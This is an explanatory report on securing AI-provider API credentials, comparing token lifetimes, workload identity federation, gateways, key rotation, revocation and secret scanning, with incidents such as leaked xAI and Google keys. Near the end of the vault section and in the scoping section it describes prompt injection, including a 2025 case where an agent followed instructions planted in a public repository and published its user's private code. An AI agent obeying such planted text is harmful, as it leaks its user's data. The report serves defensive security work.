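An intruder on a gateway can do more damage because the gateway may hold keys to several providers. Microsoft (2026) describes malicious software that searched a gateway running LiteLLM, a program for routing requests to AI models, and sent the credentials it found to the attacker. The software looked for model providers' keys, the gateway's own master key and database login details. When several keys are stolen, the owner's rate of loss is the sum of the rates on all of them. If the intruder stays, replacing the keys one at a time doesn't help.

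### A user who keeps sharing

An authorised user who willingly shares access can have software request and forward every new credential, which means 96 a day if each lasts 15 minutes. The usable window then lasts until the organisation cuts off the user or the user stops cooperating. The loss is again r multiplied by the length of that window, whatever the lifetime of each credential.

A short lifetime does help when the cooperation ends. If the user leaves the organisation or falls out with the people receiving access, the last credential shared soon expires, whereas a permanent key might keep working for months.

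### Harm from a single request

Some harm, such as the exposure of a confidential file, doesn't grow with time. If the first successful request causes a fixed amount of harm, H, the thief only needs the credential to work once. For a credential that leaks at a random moment, and with d less than T, this gives:

expected harm = H × (T − d) / T

If a thief takes 17 minutes to use a leaked credential, one with a one-hour lifetime will still work in 72 per cent of cases. If the thief needs only ten seconds, even a 15-minute credential will work 99 per cent of the time. A short lifetime therefore prevents this kind of harm only when thieves are slow to use the credentials they find.

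A single request can also create another credential, which may outlast the first. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a case from a Google report of 8 September 2026. An intruder entered a company's Google Cloud environment with a GitHub access token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder created a service account (an account for software instead of a person) with permission to change the company's cloud resources. They then exported a key for it, which they could keep using after the GitHub token expired.

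Another thief in Google's November report repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits, according to TechRadar. Because the thief could keep replacing the accounts, the owner has to estimate the loss over the whole time until the thief can no longer create them.

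## Short credential lifetimes

Workload identity federation makes lifetimes of minutes or hours practical because a program can prove its identity and get each new token without a person's help.

### How a program gets and renews a token

Suppose the retailer with the customer-service chatbot switches from a permanent key to Anthropic's version of federation. An administrator must first register the system that will verify the chatbot's identity, such as the retailer's cloud platform, and create a service account for the chatbot to use. The administrator must also write a rule that specifies which programs may use the account, what they may do and how long their tokens last.

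After that, the process runs without human involvement:

1. The cloud platform gives the chatbot's server an identity token, a short piece of text that names the platform, the program and an expiry time. The platform signs it with a private key, so nobody else can forge one.
2. The server sends the identity token to Anthropic's issuing service and specifies which rule it wants to use.
3. The issuing service checks the signature with the platform's public key and compares the token's contents with the rule.
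4. If they match, the service returns an access token with an expiry time and a scope.
5. The server attaches the access token to every request, and Anthropic checks it before running the model.
6. Shortly before the access token expires, the server starts again with a new identity token.

By default, Anthropic rejects any identity token with a total lifetime of more than an hour, according to Anthropic's *WIF reference*. It also accepts each token only once if the token carries a unique identifier, so someone who finds a used one in a log can't exchange it. If a thief exchanges a token before the chatbot does, the chatbot's attempt fails, and Anthropic records the reason in a history that the customer can read. That record is only weak evidence of theft, because faulty software that submits the same token twice leaves the same record.

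Anthropic's client software first tries to renew an access token two minutes before it expires. If it can't reach the issuing service, it keeps using the old token but reports an error if a renewal fails with 30 seconds left. So an outage of the issuing service can soon stop the chatbot too.

The check in step 3 is only as strict as the rule the administrator wrote. OpenAI, which offers a similar service, gives an example with GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on code stored on GitHub. Each job's identity token names the code repository and the branch, a separate line of development within the repository. A rule that checks only the repository would give OpenAI tokens to jobs on every branch, including experimental ones that few people have reviewed. OpenAI's example adds a condition that limits access to the main branch.

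### Token exchange and refresh tokens

Swapping one token for another in this way is called token exchange, and the internet standard RFC 8693 defines a common format for it. In OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, the program submits its identity token as the "subject token", states the token's type, and names the identity provider and the service account to use. The reply contains the access token and its expiry time. Anthropic uses a different standard, RFC 7523, for the same purpose.

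A token's lifetime starts when it is issued. If OpenAI issues a one-hour token at 12:00 and an internal service passes it to an application at 12:05, the token still expires at 13:00. OpenAI recommends renewing tokens early enough to allow for slow connections and differences between clocks.

Many login systems renew access with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program can trade for new access tokens without asking the user to log in again. OpenAI's token exchange doesn't return one, so the program must present a valid identity token or certificate each time it needs a new access token. A thief who copies only the access token therefore can't renew it.

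Refresh tokens are more useful for people, who would otherwise have to log in every hour. Anthropic promises in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* that developers never have to handle a permanent API key, because programs can use federation and people can log in from the command line. However, Anthropic's software saves the refresh token from a command-line login in the same file as the access token. Only the user's account can read this file, but malicious code running under that account could copy both tokens. The thief could then get new access tokens for as long as the refresh token worked.

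### What the main providers offer

Anthropic's federated tokens last one hour by default, although the company advertises them as expiring in minutes. Its setup wizard suggests ten minutes, and an administrator can choose anything from one minute to 24 hours. If a thief starts at once and spends at a steady rate, the average loss from a leaked 24-hour token is 144 times the loss from a ten-minute one.

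OpenAI's federated tokens last at most an hour. Administrative functions still require an Admin key, so a customer can't use federation to replace its most powerful OpenAI credential. Admin keys can have an expiry time, however, according to OpenAI's *Admin API Keys*. Anthropic issues federated tokens for administration, with some restrictions on what they can change.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers two kinds of API key for Bedrock. A short-term key lasts up to 12 hours or until the login session behind it ends, whichever is sooner. It has the same permissions as the person or program that generated it, and it works only in the AWS region where it was generated, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*. A long-term key lasts at least one day and can be set never to expire. In *API keys*, AWS recommends long-term keys only for trying out Bedrock.

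Companies can enforce that advice. AWS (2025) introduced controls that let an administrator limit how long new Bedrock keys last and which kinds people may use. One of AWS's sample policies, which it describes as allowing only short-lived keys, permits keys that last up to 90 days. A limit that long would barely reduce the average loss in a theft like METR's.

Google has changed its keys for the Gemini API without making them short-lived. Its older "standard" keys identify a project but not the person or program making the request. Each new "authorization" key belongs to a service account, which gives customers finer control over permissions. Google announced that the Gemini API would stop accepting standard keys in September 2026. Its instructions for creating the new keys don't mention an expiry date, though Google does offer short-lived tokens for live voice and video sessions.

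A program on Microsoft's Azure cloud can use its Azure managed identity to get access to another company's models. Microsoft issues tokens for this identity, so the customer doesn't have to store a long-lived secret. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* explains how to exchange one of these tokens for an OpenAI token, which has the usual one-hour limit.

| Credential | Default lifetime | Maximum lifetime | Does the provider still offer ordinary API keys? |
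|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic federated token | 1 hour; the setup wizard suggests 10 minutes | 24 hours | Yes, including keys that never expire |
| Anthropic token for iPhone and Mac apps | 1 hour | 1 hour | Yes, as above |
| OpenAI federated token, including for programs on Microsoft Azure | Up to 1 hour | 1 hour | Yes |
| OpenAI client secret for voice sessions | 10 minutes to start sessions | 2 hours to start sessions | Yes |
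| Google token for live Gemini sessions | 1 minute to start a session, 30 minutes to use it | The developer sets both limits | Yes, with no stated expiry |
| AWS short-term Bedrock key | Length of the login session, up to 12 hours | 12 hours | Yes, including keys that never expire |

Permanent keys remain popular because they are convenient. Anthropic recommends ordinary API keys for prototypes, scripts and work on a developer's own computer. An organisation can set a maximum lifetime for new keys created in the console, so none of them can be permanent. People then have to replace their keys by hand, and Anthropic sends no reminder if a key's lifetime is under a week.

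A permanent key can also stay in use after a switch to federation. If a server has both a key and federation settings, Anthropic's client software uses the key. The chatbot still works normally, so its owner may believe that it now uses short-lived tokens. Anthropic therefore tells customers to check which credential the software is using, remove the old key from every place that supplies it, and then delete it. OpenAI's programming tool Codex uses federation even when a key is stored. That avoids the confusion, but the old key can still leak until someone deletes it.

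### Tokens for browsers, phones and voice calls

Routing live audio through a voice application's own server adds a delay, so it is faster for a user's browser or phone to connect directly to the model provider. The permanent key still stays on the application's server, out of users' reach, and the server requests a very short-lived token for each user.

OpenAI calls these tokens client secrets. By default they last ten minutes, and a developer can choose any lifetime from ten seconds to two hours. OpenAI's *Create client secret* explains that this lifetime limits only when someone can start a session. A conversation already under way may continue after the secret expires, and a single secret can start several sessions. Someone who steals a secret in its last minute could therefore open several conversations that outlast it. The owner's estimate of the possible loss should cover the time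 until the last session ends.

Google's *Ephemeral tokens* describes a stricter arrangement. By default, a token can start only one session, the user has one minute to start it, and messages must stop after 30 minutes. An automated thief could use a token within that minute, since strangers in one decoy experiment used stolen credentials within ten seconds. But the thief would have to connect before the real user, whose browser normally connects straight away. A developer can also lock Google's tokens to a specific model and settings. OpenAI lets a developer attach settings to a client secret, but whoever connects can override them.

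None of this helps if the application's server gives tokens to anyone who asks, because an outsider could request a new one whenever the last expired. Google warns that its tokens are only as secure as the server's own method of checking users. An application that offers voice chat to anonymous visitors therefore needs to limit how many tokens it issues and how much each visitor can use.

Anthropic offers a stronger check for iPhone and Mac apps. It uses Apple's App Attest service to confirm that a request comes from an unmodified copy of the developer's registered app. The device then receives a one-hour token that only lets it send messages to the model. This blocks fake versions of the app but doesn't stop a person from misusing the real one.

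### Stealing the root credential

How easily a thief can steal the root credential, and so obtain new tokens, depends on how the program first proves its identity.

On many cloud platforms, the program doesn't hold a secret for this purpose. It requests an identity token from the platform, which can identify the server that sent the request. A thief would normally need to run code on that server to get a token this way.

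Other arrangements begin with an ordinary password. In *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, a tutorial from the identity software company WSO2, an AI agent logs in to WSO2's server with an ID and a secret. The server gives the agent an identity token, which Anthropic exchanges for an access token. This avoids permanent API keys, as the tutorial says, but the customer now has a long-lived secret in another system instead of Anthropic's, and anyone who copies it along with the agent's ID can go through the same steps.

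The move may still be worthwhile, because the customer can disable the agent in one place and the customer's identity server may have better monitoring than the model provider. But if the secret sits in the same configuration file that used to hold the API key, it is just as easy to leak. Bedrock's short-term keys have a similar weakness, because a thief who has the credentials of an account that can generate these keys can make a new one when the first expires.

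OpenAI also accepts a certificate as proof of identity. A certificate is a signed file paired with a private key, and someone who steals both can obtain tokens. The issuer can normally revoke a certificate by adding it to a public list or marking it as invalid in an online service, but OpenAI's token exchange checks neither. If a customer only revokes a stolen certificate, the thief can keep obtaining tokens until the certificate expires. To prevent this, the customer also has to change its settings at OpenAI, for example by disabling the rule that accepts the certificate.

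### Tokens that outlast their owner's access

Self-contained tokens include an expiry time, permissions and a signature, so a server can verify them without contacting the system that issued them. This makes checking fast, but the server may still accept a token after its owner has lost access.

Federation has this problem when the chatbot exchanges its identity token for an access token. If the retailer disables the chatbot's identity on its cloud platform, the platform stops issuing identity tokens, but Anthropic can still accept one issued a moment earlier. To limit the delay, Anthropic makes each access token expire after the lifetime set in the administrator's rule or twice the time left on the identity token, whichever is shorter. The company says an access token can therefore outlast the identity behind it by only a small margin.

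The size of that margin follows from the rule. Suppose the identity token lasts I minutes, the rule allows access tokens of L minutes, and the exchange happens when the identity token has x minutes left. If the retailer disables the chatbot just after the platform issues the identity token, and does nothing at Anthropic's end, access can continue for:

(I − x) + the smaller of L and 2x

If L is at most 2I, this is greatest when x is half of L, and the maximum is I + L/2. For a one-hour identity token, access can continue for up to 65 minutes if the rule allows ten-minute access tokens, and up to 90 minutes with Anthropic's one-hour default. If the rule allows 24-hour access tokens, the limit of twice the remaining time applies instead, and the maximum is two hours. These figures exclude the 30 seconds that Anthropic allows for differences between clocks.

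OpenAI's limit is simpler, because its access token expires no later than the identity token. With a one-hour identity token, access would end within an hour of the retailer disabling the chatbot. Access could continue for longer if the identity token had a longer lifetime.

A provider can avoid such delays by also checking the owner's current permissions on every request, as AWS can with Bedrock's short-term keys. AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock* describes a short-term key as a signed web address with the same permissions and expiry as the credentials that generated it. The customer can't delete an individual short-term key, but can end the login session behind it or add a policy that blocks all of the owner's API keys, including legitimate ones.

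### Gateways for providers with permanent keys

If a provider offers only permanent keys, a customer can still give its own staff and programs short-lived credentials by running a gateway. Callers send their requests to the gateway with a temporary credential that the provider does not recognise. The gateway checks this credential, replaces it with the provider's key and forwards the request to the provider. If the temporary credential leaks, the thief can use it only through the gateway and only until it expires.

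A gateway's callers can get these credentials the same way the retailer's chatbot does. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many providers' models through one service, accepts an identity token from a customer's systems and returns a short-lived OpenRouter token, but only on its business and enterprise plans.

Other gateways give callers ordinary keys with an optional expiry time. LLM Gateway, for example, lets customers create keys that last for minutes, hours or days, but its keys don't expire by default. Customers can also reactivate an expired key with a new expiry date, which could make a stolen copy work again. Anthropic's expired keys can't be reactivated, so its customers have to create new ones.

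OpenAI Key Server, a free program by a developer who writes as hi120ki, instead gives people real OpenAI keys for a limited time. When a user logs in with a Google account, the program creates a key and a service account for them if an administrator has approved them or their organisation. After 24 hours, by default, it revokes the key and deletes both the key and the service account.

Users then connect directly to OpenAI, so the key server doesn't have to handle every request. But the server needs administrative access to the OpenAI account to create keys, so someone who broke into it could do far more damage than someone who stole one user's key. The keys also expire only when the server deletes them, so if it stopped running before the 24 hours were up, a leaked key would presumably keep working until someone noticed.

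### An experiment with keys kept away from an AI agent

AI agents give gateways another purpose. An agent that never receives a key can't give it away, as the agent in METR's case did.

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a system designed on this principle and made by their employer. To use an outside service, an agent chooses from a list of connections that an administrator has set up. A separate part of the system adds the credential after the request leaves the environment where the agent's code runs. Each credential should go only to the address registered for that connection.

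The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026. One used a connection to GitHub and the other used one to FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They ran code in the same kind of isolated environment that an agent would use and looked for ways to find or misuse the credentials. Before each test, they wrote down the result they expected from a secure system.

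They found no credentials in the environment's 20 variables, which are settings that programs often use to store keys, or in 12 file locations where credentials commonly appear. They also sent requests to three websites that return a copy of whatever they receive, and none of the copies contained a credential. OpenAI's API rejected requests from the environment because the requests had no credentials, even while the GitHub connection was active. Two internal addresses where cloud servers can normally get credentials did not respond.

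These results would mean little if the environment had no working internet connection or if the vault never supplied credentials, so the researchers also made a request to GitHub that needed a credential. It succeeded. All 16 security tests gave the expected result.

The FRED connection kept its key secret but did not work, because the vault put the key in a request header and FRED requires it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues counted this separately from the security tests, since nothing leaked. But a company with dozens of services would have to test each connection, and developers who find a broken one may be tempted to paste the key into the agent's chat.

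The study provides good evidence that the vault blocks several simple ways of finding a key, but much less evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. The researchers did not test what happens if a registered service redirects a request elsewhere, or if an attacker takes over that service. They also did not check how the vault encrypts its keys, how it separates customers, or who at the company can access the keys. They tested only two connections, neither to an AI model, and did not repeat the tests to see whether results varied.

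Hiding a key also does not stop an agent from misusing it. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, which can lead it to send harmful requests through a legitimate connection. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. They judged that the vault reduced the score from 25 to 4 for keys pasted into prompts, but only from 25 to 12 for prompt injection and from 20 to 15 for connections with more permissions than they need. These scores are the opinions of people who work for the vault's maker, but the pattern is plausible because a hidden key has the same permissions as a visible one.

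In METR's case, the attacker copied the key and used it elsewhere for three weeks, which a vault would probably have prevented. The attacker could still have used the agent, and any model connected to it, but only until someone closed the researcher's public web application or fixed its login.

### Many keys in one place

A vault or gateway gives a thief fewer places to steal a provider's key, but a break-in there can expose every key at once. Microsoft described a 2026 compromise of LiteLLM in which malware searched for the gateway's master key and database login details as well as the providers' keys.

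Short-lived credentials for the gateway's callers would not have protected any of these. The gateway could not work without the providers' keys on it or within its reach. An attacker who copied those keys could use them directly with the providers, bypassing the gateway's expiry times, spending limits and logs. An attacker with the master key might also be able to create new credentials for the gateway.

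Another example of this risk, cited by Kenney and colleagues, comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications. On 1 June 2024, it disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their applications and advised those affected to replace their credentials. The disclosure does not establish that the intruder copied or used every secret, but customers who had done nothing wrong still had to act as if theirs had leaked.

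Whether a gateway reduces the overall damage from theft depends on how much better its owner protects it than the servers that held the keys before. Suppose a company has ten teams, each with a key on its own server, and each server has a 5 per cent chance of a break-in each year. On average, intruders would steal half a key a year. If the company moves all ten keys to one gateway with the same 5 per cent risk, the average stays the same. If better security reduces the gateway's risk to 1 per cent, the average falls to a tenth of a key a year. Even then, the company is much more likely to lose all ten keys in the same year than it was with separate servers, because that now takes one break-in instead of ten.

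A gateway also helps keep copies of the keys out of chats, logs and shared code, which this comparison leaves out. For a company whose developers often leak keys by accident, that benefit may outweigh the risk of a larger loss. A company with only one application and a well-protected server gains less, since the gateway is another system to secure.

The company can reduce the possible loss by not storing permanent keys on the gateway when it has an alternative. A gateway can use federation to obtain its own short-lived tokens from Anthropic or OpenAI. If software copied everything on the gateway once and then lost access, the tokens it took for those two providers would typically expire within an hour. The company would still have to replace permanent keys for other providers by hand, and an intruder who stayed on the gateway could keep requesting new tokens in its name.

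## Key rotation and revocation

Permanent keys remain on many gateways and on servers whose owners have not switched to federation. Owners can still shorten the time a leaked key works by replacing these keys regularly and disabling any that leak.

### Replacing a key without interruption

Most software would stop working if its owner deleted a key before installing a new one. To avoid this, the owner lets both keys work for a while. If the retailer's chatbot ran on six servers that shared one permanent key, the retailer would:

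1. Create a second key with the same permissions.
2. Install it on all six servers and anywhere else that uses the old key.
3. Watch the provider's usage records until the old key receives no more requests.
4. Disable the old key.
5. Delete it once nothing has failed for some time.

Some programs may still use the old key even after requests succeed with the new one. A program that runs only at the end of the month, for example, might not use its key for weeks. Disabling the old key before deleting it lets the retailer enable it again if a forgotten program fails.

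Watching for use of the old key after rotation can also reveal a theft. In METR's case, the thief's requests were hard to distinguish from the organisation's own large evaluations. If METR had moved all its software to a new key, only the thief would still have been using the old one.

Larger companies often keep their keys in a central system that supplies them to programs. Basak, Neil and colleagues (2022), in *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?*, describe one such system, Knox, which labels each version of a key. Programs should use the "primary" version. An "active" version still works, and an "inactive" one is disabled. Administrators can therefore switch machines to a new key gradually without interrupting the service.

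### How the overlap lengthens a key's life

If the owner creates a new key every R days and leaves the old one working for another O days, then:

effective lifetime = R + O

The table shows how a one-week overlap affects the average loss from a single leaked key, assuming the thief starts at once, spends at METR's rate of about $29,000 a day, and would otherwise go unnoticed for three weeks.

| New key every | Effective lifetime with a one-week overlap | Average loss with no overlap | Average loss with a one-week overlap |
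|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 97 days | $530,000 | $535,000 |
| 30 days | 37 days | $390,000 | $430,000 |
| 7 days | 14 days | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 day | 8 days | $14,000 | $114,000 |

Keeping old keys working for a week after they are replaced hardly matters for a 90-day key, but with daily rotation it makes the average loss about eight times as large. A company that creates a key every day and keeps each old one working for a week has eight working keys at any time. Reducing the overlap to one day would lower the average loss from $114,000 to about $29,000.

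### Replacing a key after a leak

In a scheduled rotation, the owner can keep the old key active until every program has switched to the new one. Doing the same after a leak lets the thief keep using the old key until the last program switches. The software company Proof still tells its customers to create a replacement before revoking a leaked key, so that their applications keep working.

Creating the new key takes little time, but installing it everywhere may take hours. Suppose installation takes h hours, the thief spends r dollars an hour, and an outage would cost the owner s dollars an hour. Leaving the old key active during installation costs r × h, while revoking it first costs s × h. Revoking first therefore costs less if r is greater than s, however long installation takes.

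The owner rarely knows r during an emergency. This rate averaged about $1,200 an hour in METR's case and may have reached $125,000 an hour in the theft that supplied Jet Night. If the key also unlocks confidential files or an unreleased model, a single request may do serious harm. Revoking first is therefore safer for most AI keys, unless people depend on the software for something urgent such as medical care.

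### Why revocation is slower than it looks

A provider may disable a key within seconds of being asked, but the request can come months after the leak. The xAI key published in early 2025 shows that a warning may not reach anyone who will act on it.

GitGuardian first warned the employee who had published the key, but the key still worked 59 days later. GitGuardian then contacted xAI's security team. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), xAI told GitGuardian to report the problem through its bug bounty programme, which handles reports of security flaws from outsiders. A few hours later, the code repository disappeared from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity does not report when xAI revoked the key, so it worked for at least 59 days after the first warning.

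The key gave access to models including an unreleased version of xAI's chatbot Grok and one called grok-spacex-2024-11-04. KrebsOnSecurity reported no misuse, but anyone who found the key during those two months could have sent requests to these models.

KrebsOnSecurity reported that the key Marko Elez published that July gave access to at least 52 models, the newest created four days before the leak. Elez worked for the US government, so the person who received the warning may not have been able to disable the key.

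Owners of leaked credentials often do not respond to warnings. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian looked for leaked private keys for website certificates, the files that let a browser verify a site's identity. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that the company sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations and received replies to fewer than 10 per cent. It then contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates, which revoked them all. The issuer of a credential can usually disable it without knowing which employee leaked it or waiting for that person to respond.

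Once the owner knows about the leak, they must find every program that uses the key. GitGuardian studied secrets that the malicious software Shai-Hulud 2 had collected from 6,943 machines. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and the output of programming tools. Most of the machines were servers that automatically test and build software, rather than personal computers. An owner who overlooks one of these copies may find out only when something stops working.

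Revocation may also take time to reach every system that accepts the credential. If a gateway caches a successful key check for five minutes, it may accept the key for up to five minutes after the owner disables it. Self-contained tokens can cause longer delays. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Space is My Zone* that Hugging Face did not cancel existing access tokens when an AI application changed hands, so someone who had generated tokens beforehand could still access the application under its new owner. The researchers reported the flaw to Hugging Face.

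Ganesan proposes to speed up both detection and revocation for AI agents. In his design, software on the agent's machine holds its keys and destroys them when the company's identity system announces that it has revoked the agent's access. Each use of a key also carries a higher number than the last. If a service receives a number that has not increased, it treats the key as copied and revokes it.

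### Automatic revocation through secret scanning

GitHub avoids much of this delay by searching public code for text that matches the format of known credentials. It sends any credential issued by a company in its partner programme straight to that company, and can also alert the people who manage the code. A feature called push protection blocks a change that contains a credential before anyone can see it.

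Anthropic and OpenAI are both in the partner programme. GitHub (2024) announced that Anthropic would revoke any exposed credential it received and notify the user. Anthropic's *API key best practices* confirms that the company deactivates exposed keys automatically. The arrangement covers five types of Anthropic credential, including Admin keys, according to GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns*. GitHub said in an older announcement that OpenAI keys are disabled within a few seconds of detection. The fastest stranger in Entro's experiment needed nine minutes, so a key disabled at that speed would stop working well before then.

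The programme also includes Alibaba Cloud and AWS, though not AWS's temporary session credentials, which expire on their own. Lovable Labs, which makes a tool for building applications with AI, joined in August 2026, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026).

Companies that join GitHub's secret scanning program do not always revoke leaked keys. In *GitHub Secret Scanning Partnership* (2024), WorkOS, which is not an AI provider, promises only to notify developers immediately and leaves them to replace the secret. The owner of a leaked key therefore needs to know both whether the provider is a partner and what it does when a key leaks.

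GitHub has introduced weaker measures for several other AI providers:

- **DeepSeek, Cohere and Google Gemini:** GitHub's *Secret protection expands default pattern support* (2025) added detection of these keys, apparently only to alert the people who manage the code.
- **xAI, OpenRouter and Replicate:** nine days after Elez published his key, GitHub's *Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors* (2025) introduced tests that show whether a leaked key from these companies still works. DeepSeek keys followed in March 2026, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates* (2026).
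- **Mistral AI:** GitHub began blocking changes that contain its keys by default in August 2026.

None of these measures disables a key that has already leaked, but alerts can help someone find the right person to disable it. For some providers, including Cohere, alerts now show the key's owner, project and expiry date if the provider supplies them.

GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in public code in 2025, including 113,000 DeepSeek keys. It attributes part of the problem to the delay before scanners and push protection cover new providers.

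Scanning public code also misses many leaks. GitGuardian found that 28 per cent of the incidents it recorded inside organisations in 2025 began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira. METR's agent gave its key to the attacker in a conversation, which GitHub could not have scanned.

A company can extend automatic revocation to its private code by buying its own scanner. GitGuardian's scanner can deactivate a leaked Anthropic key, but GitGuardian's *Claude API Key* explains that the customer must first give it an Admin key for the same organisation. That Admin key is more powerful than most of the credentials the scanner looks for.

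### Keys that still work years later

Each year GitGuardian retests secrets that worked when it first found them in public code. In January 2025, nearly 70 per cent of those from 2022 still worked. A year later the figure was just over 64 per cent. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) also gives figures for later years:

| Year of the leak | Share still valid in the latest results |
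|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Owners who disable leaked secrets seem to do so early. Almost a quarter of the secrets from 2025 had already stopped working, while only about one in twelve of the 2022 secrets that still worked at the first test had stopped working by the second, a year later. At that pace, disabling half of the rest would take more than seven years.

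In its summary, GitGuardian applies the 64 per cent to all secrets leaked in 2022, but it retested only those it had confirmed as valid that year. The figures also cover every kind of secret it can test, from database passwords to cloud keys, so the share for AI keys could be quite different. That share is probably lower for OpenAI and Anthropic keys in public GitHub code, since both companies disable those automatically.

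GitGuardian, which sells tools for managing secrets, says progress is slow because companies lack a reliable way to replace secrets. It argues that teams leave a leaked key in place because they fear breaking the software that uses it. That is plausible, but retesting a key doesn't show whether someone is afraid to replace it or its owner has forgotten the account.

### The dispute over scheduled rotation

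Security specialists agree that owners should replace a leaked key, but disagree about whether to replace keys on a schedule when nobody suspects a leak.

Critics of scheduled key rotation point to research on forced password changes. People who must choose a new password every few months often make a small change to the old one, such as raising the number at the end, so someone who knows the old password can guess the new one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used security guidance, therefore advises against changing passwords on a schedule. It still requires a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

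The argument about guessing does not apply to API keys, because the provider's computer generates each key at random and the old key does not help a thief guess the new one. NIST's advice concerns secrets that people have to remember, and people do not need to memorise API keys.

The critics also argue that a thief who steals a password usually uses it long before the next scheduled change. This point does apply to AI keys, which thieves often try within minutes. In a theft like METR's, rotating keys every 90 days would therefore prevent little of the loss. An intruder who is still on the machine could also take the new key.

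Changing keys by hand is also tedious, so people look for shortcuts. They may send the new key to colleagues in a chat, or leave the old one active in case something breaks. About 60 per cent of the problems that GitGuardian's software flagged among its customers were secrets still in use long after they should have expired. Mistakes during rotation can also cause outages, such as the 14-hour Microsoft Azure failure in 2021 that Basak and colleagues mention.

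Defenders reply that scheduled rotation disables leaked keys even when nobody has noticed the leak. A thief may find a key in an old log months after someone copied it there, or a former employee may still have one. Basak and colleagues reviewed 54 blog articles and forum posts and found advice from practitioners to periodically revoke and replace secrets that cannot have an expiry date. The review did not test whether this works.

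A rotation schedule would have helped with the xAI key. If xAI had replaced the key every 30 days with a three-day overlap, the published copy would have stopped working within 33 days of the leak, even if everyone ignored the warning. But the new key might have leaked too if the employee had put it in the same public file.

The other main argument for regular rotation is that practice makes emergency rotation reliable. A team that replaces a key every month learns which programs use it and finds forgotten copies while there is still time to fix them. This is a good reason to rotate API keys, but it hardly applies to passwords, because one person can change a password without breaking a dozen programs. GitGuardian's retests are consistent with the argument, since they suggest that many owners cannot or will not replace a key even after it leaks. However, the retests do not compare teams that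 practise rotation with teams that don't.

Routine key rotation is good practice for an emergency only if it resembles one. A team that always lets the old and new keys overlap for a week never learns what happens when it has to disable a key at once. It could find out by occasionally disabling the old key an hour after installing the new one, at a quiet time and with someone ready to re-enable it.

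Rotating API keys by hand every 90 days has some value as practice but offers little protection against a thief who acts quickly. If software creates, installs and disables the keys, the owner can replace them daily, with a short overlap between old and new. That limits the damage from a copied key much as a one-day expiry would, but the software needs permission to create keys, so a thief who gains control of it can create them too.

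## Restricting what a credential allows and who can use it

Even with daily rotation, a thief may have a working key for most of a day. Owners can reduce the damage during that time by narrowing the key's scope, capping the spending it allows, or making it useless to anyone who has only a copy.

### Narrowing the scope

The retailer's chatbot needs one model and its own stored documents. Since a key can use every file in its workspace, the retailer should give the chatbot its own workspace, separate from the finance team's files.

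The operations a key allows matter as much as the data it can reach. Basak and colleagues mention a leaked key for Amazon's storage service that also had permission to start servers. An attacker started 140 of them overnight, and the owner received a bill for about $6,000. Without that permission, the attacker could have reached the stored data but could not have run up the bill this way.

A narrowly scoped credential also limits what an AI agent can do if someone tricks it. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which an attacker left instructions in a public GitHub repository. An agent read them, copied material from its user's private repositories and published it. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach, although the task involved only one.

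An owner can also restrict where requests may come from. Google lets customers limit a key to particular IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network), websites or apps. A thief who copies a key restricted to the address of the retailer's server can't use it from elsewhere. Website restrictions are much weaker, because the caller's own software reports the website, and a thief can make it report an allowed one. Address restrictions suit servers better than laptops, whose addresses change as people move.

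### How Google's map keys became Gemini keys

A key's scope can widen long after its owner has published it. Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that this happened to thousands of Google keys. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes software that finds leaked secrets.

For years, Google told developers they could safely put certain API keys in public web pages. A website with an embedded Google map, for example, included a key that identified which customer's project to bill. The key did not protect any private data, so it did not need to be secret.

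Google later used the same kind of key for Gemini. By default, a new key worked with every service enabled in its project. If a developer enabled the Gemini API, any unrestricted map key in the same project began to work with Gemini too, and Google didn't warn the owner. Anyone who copied the key from the web page could then read files stored through the Gemini API, run models at the owner's expense, or use up the owner's quota.

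Truffle Security searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. When the researchers tried the key, Gemini accepted it and returned a list of available models.

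The count covers only pages in that archive, and it doesn't show how many of the projects held private files or whether thieves had already found the keys. The Hacker News reported that Quokka, a mobile security company, found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps, but that figure doesn't show how many of the keys worked with Gemini.

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the keys were working as intended. In early December, after the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites, Google changed its mind and asked for the full list of exposed keys. By 12 December it had begun to block those keys from Gemini, but on 2 February it was still working on the underlying flaw.

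The researchers published their findings on 26 February 2026. PPC Land noted that Google was still telling developers that day, in the security checklist for its app-building platform Firebase, that Firebase keys were not secret.

Google then closed the gap in stages. On 7 May the Gemini API began to block unrestricted keys that had been unused for a long time, and on 19 June it stopped accepting any unrestricted keys. The last step, planned for September, was to switch from standard keys to authorization keys, which by default work only with Gemini.

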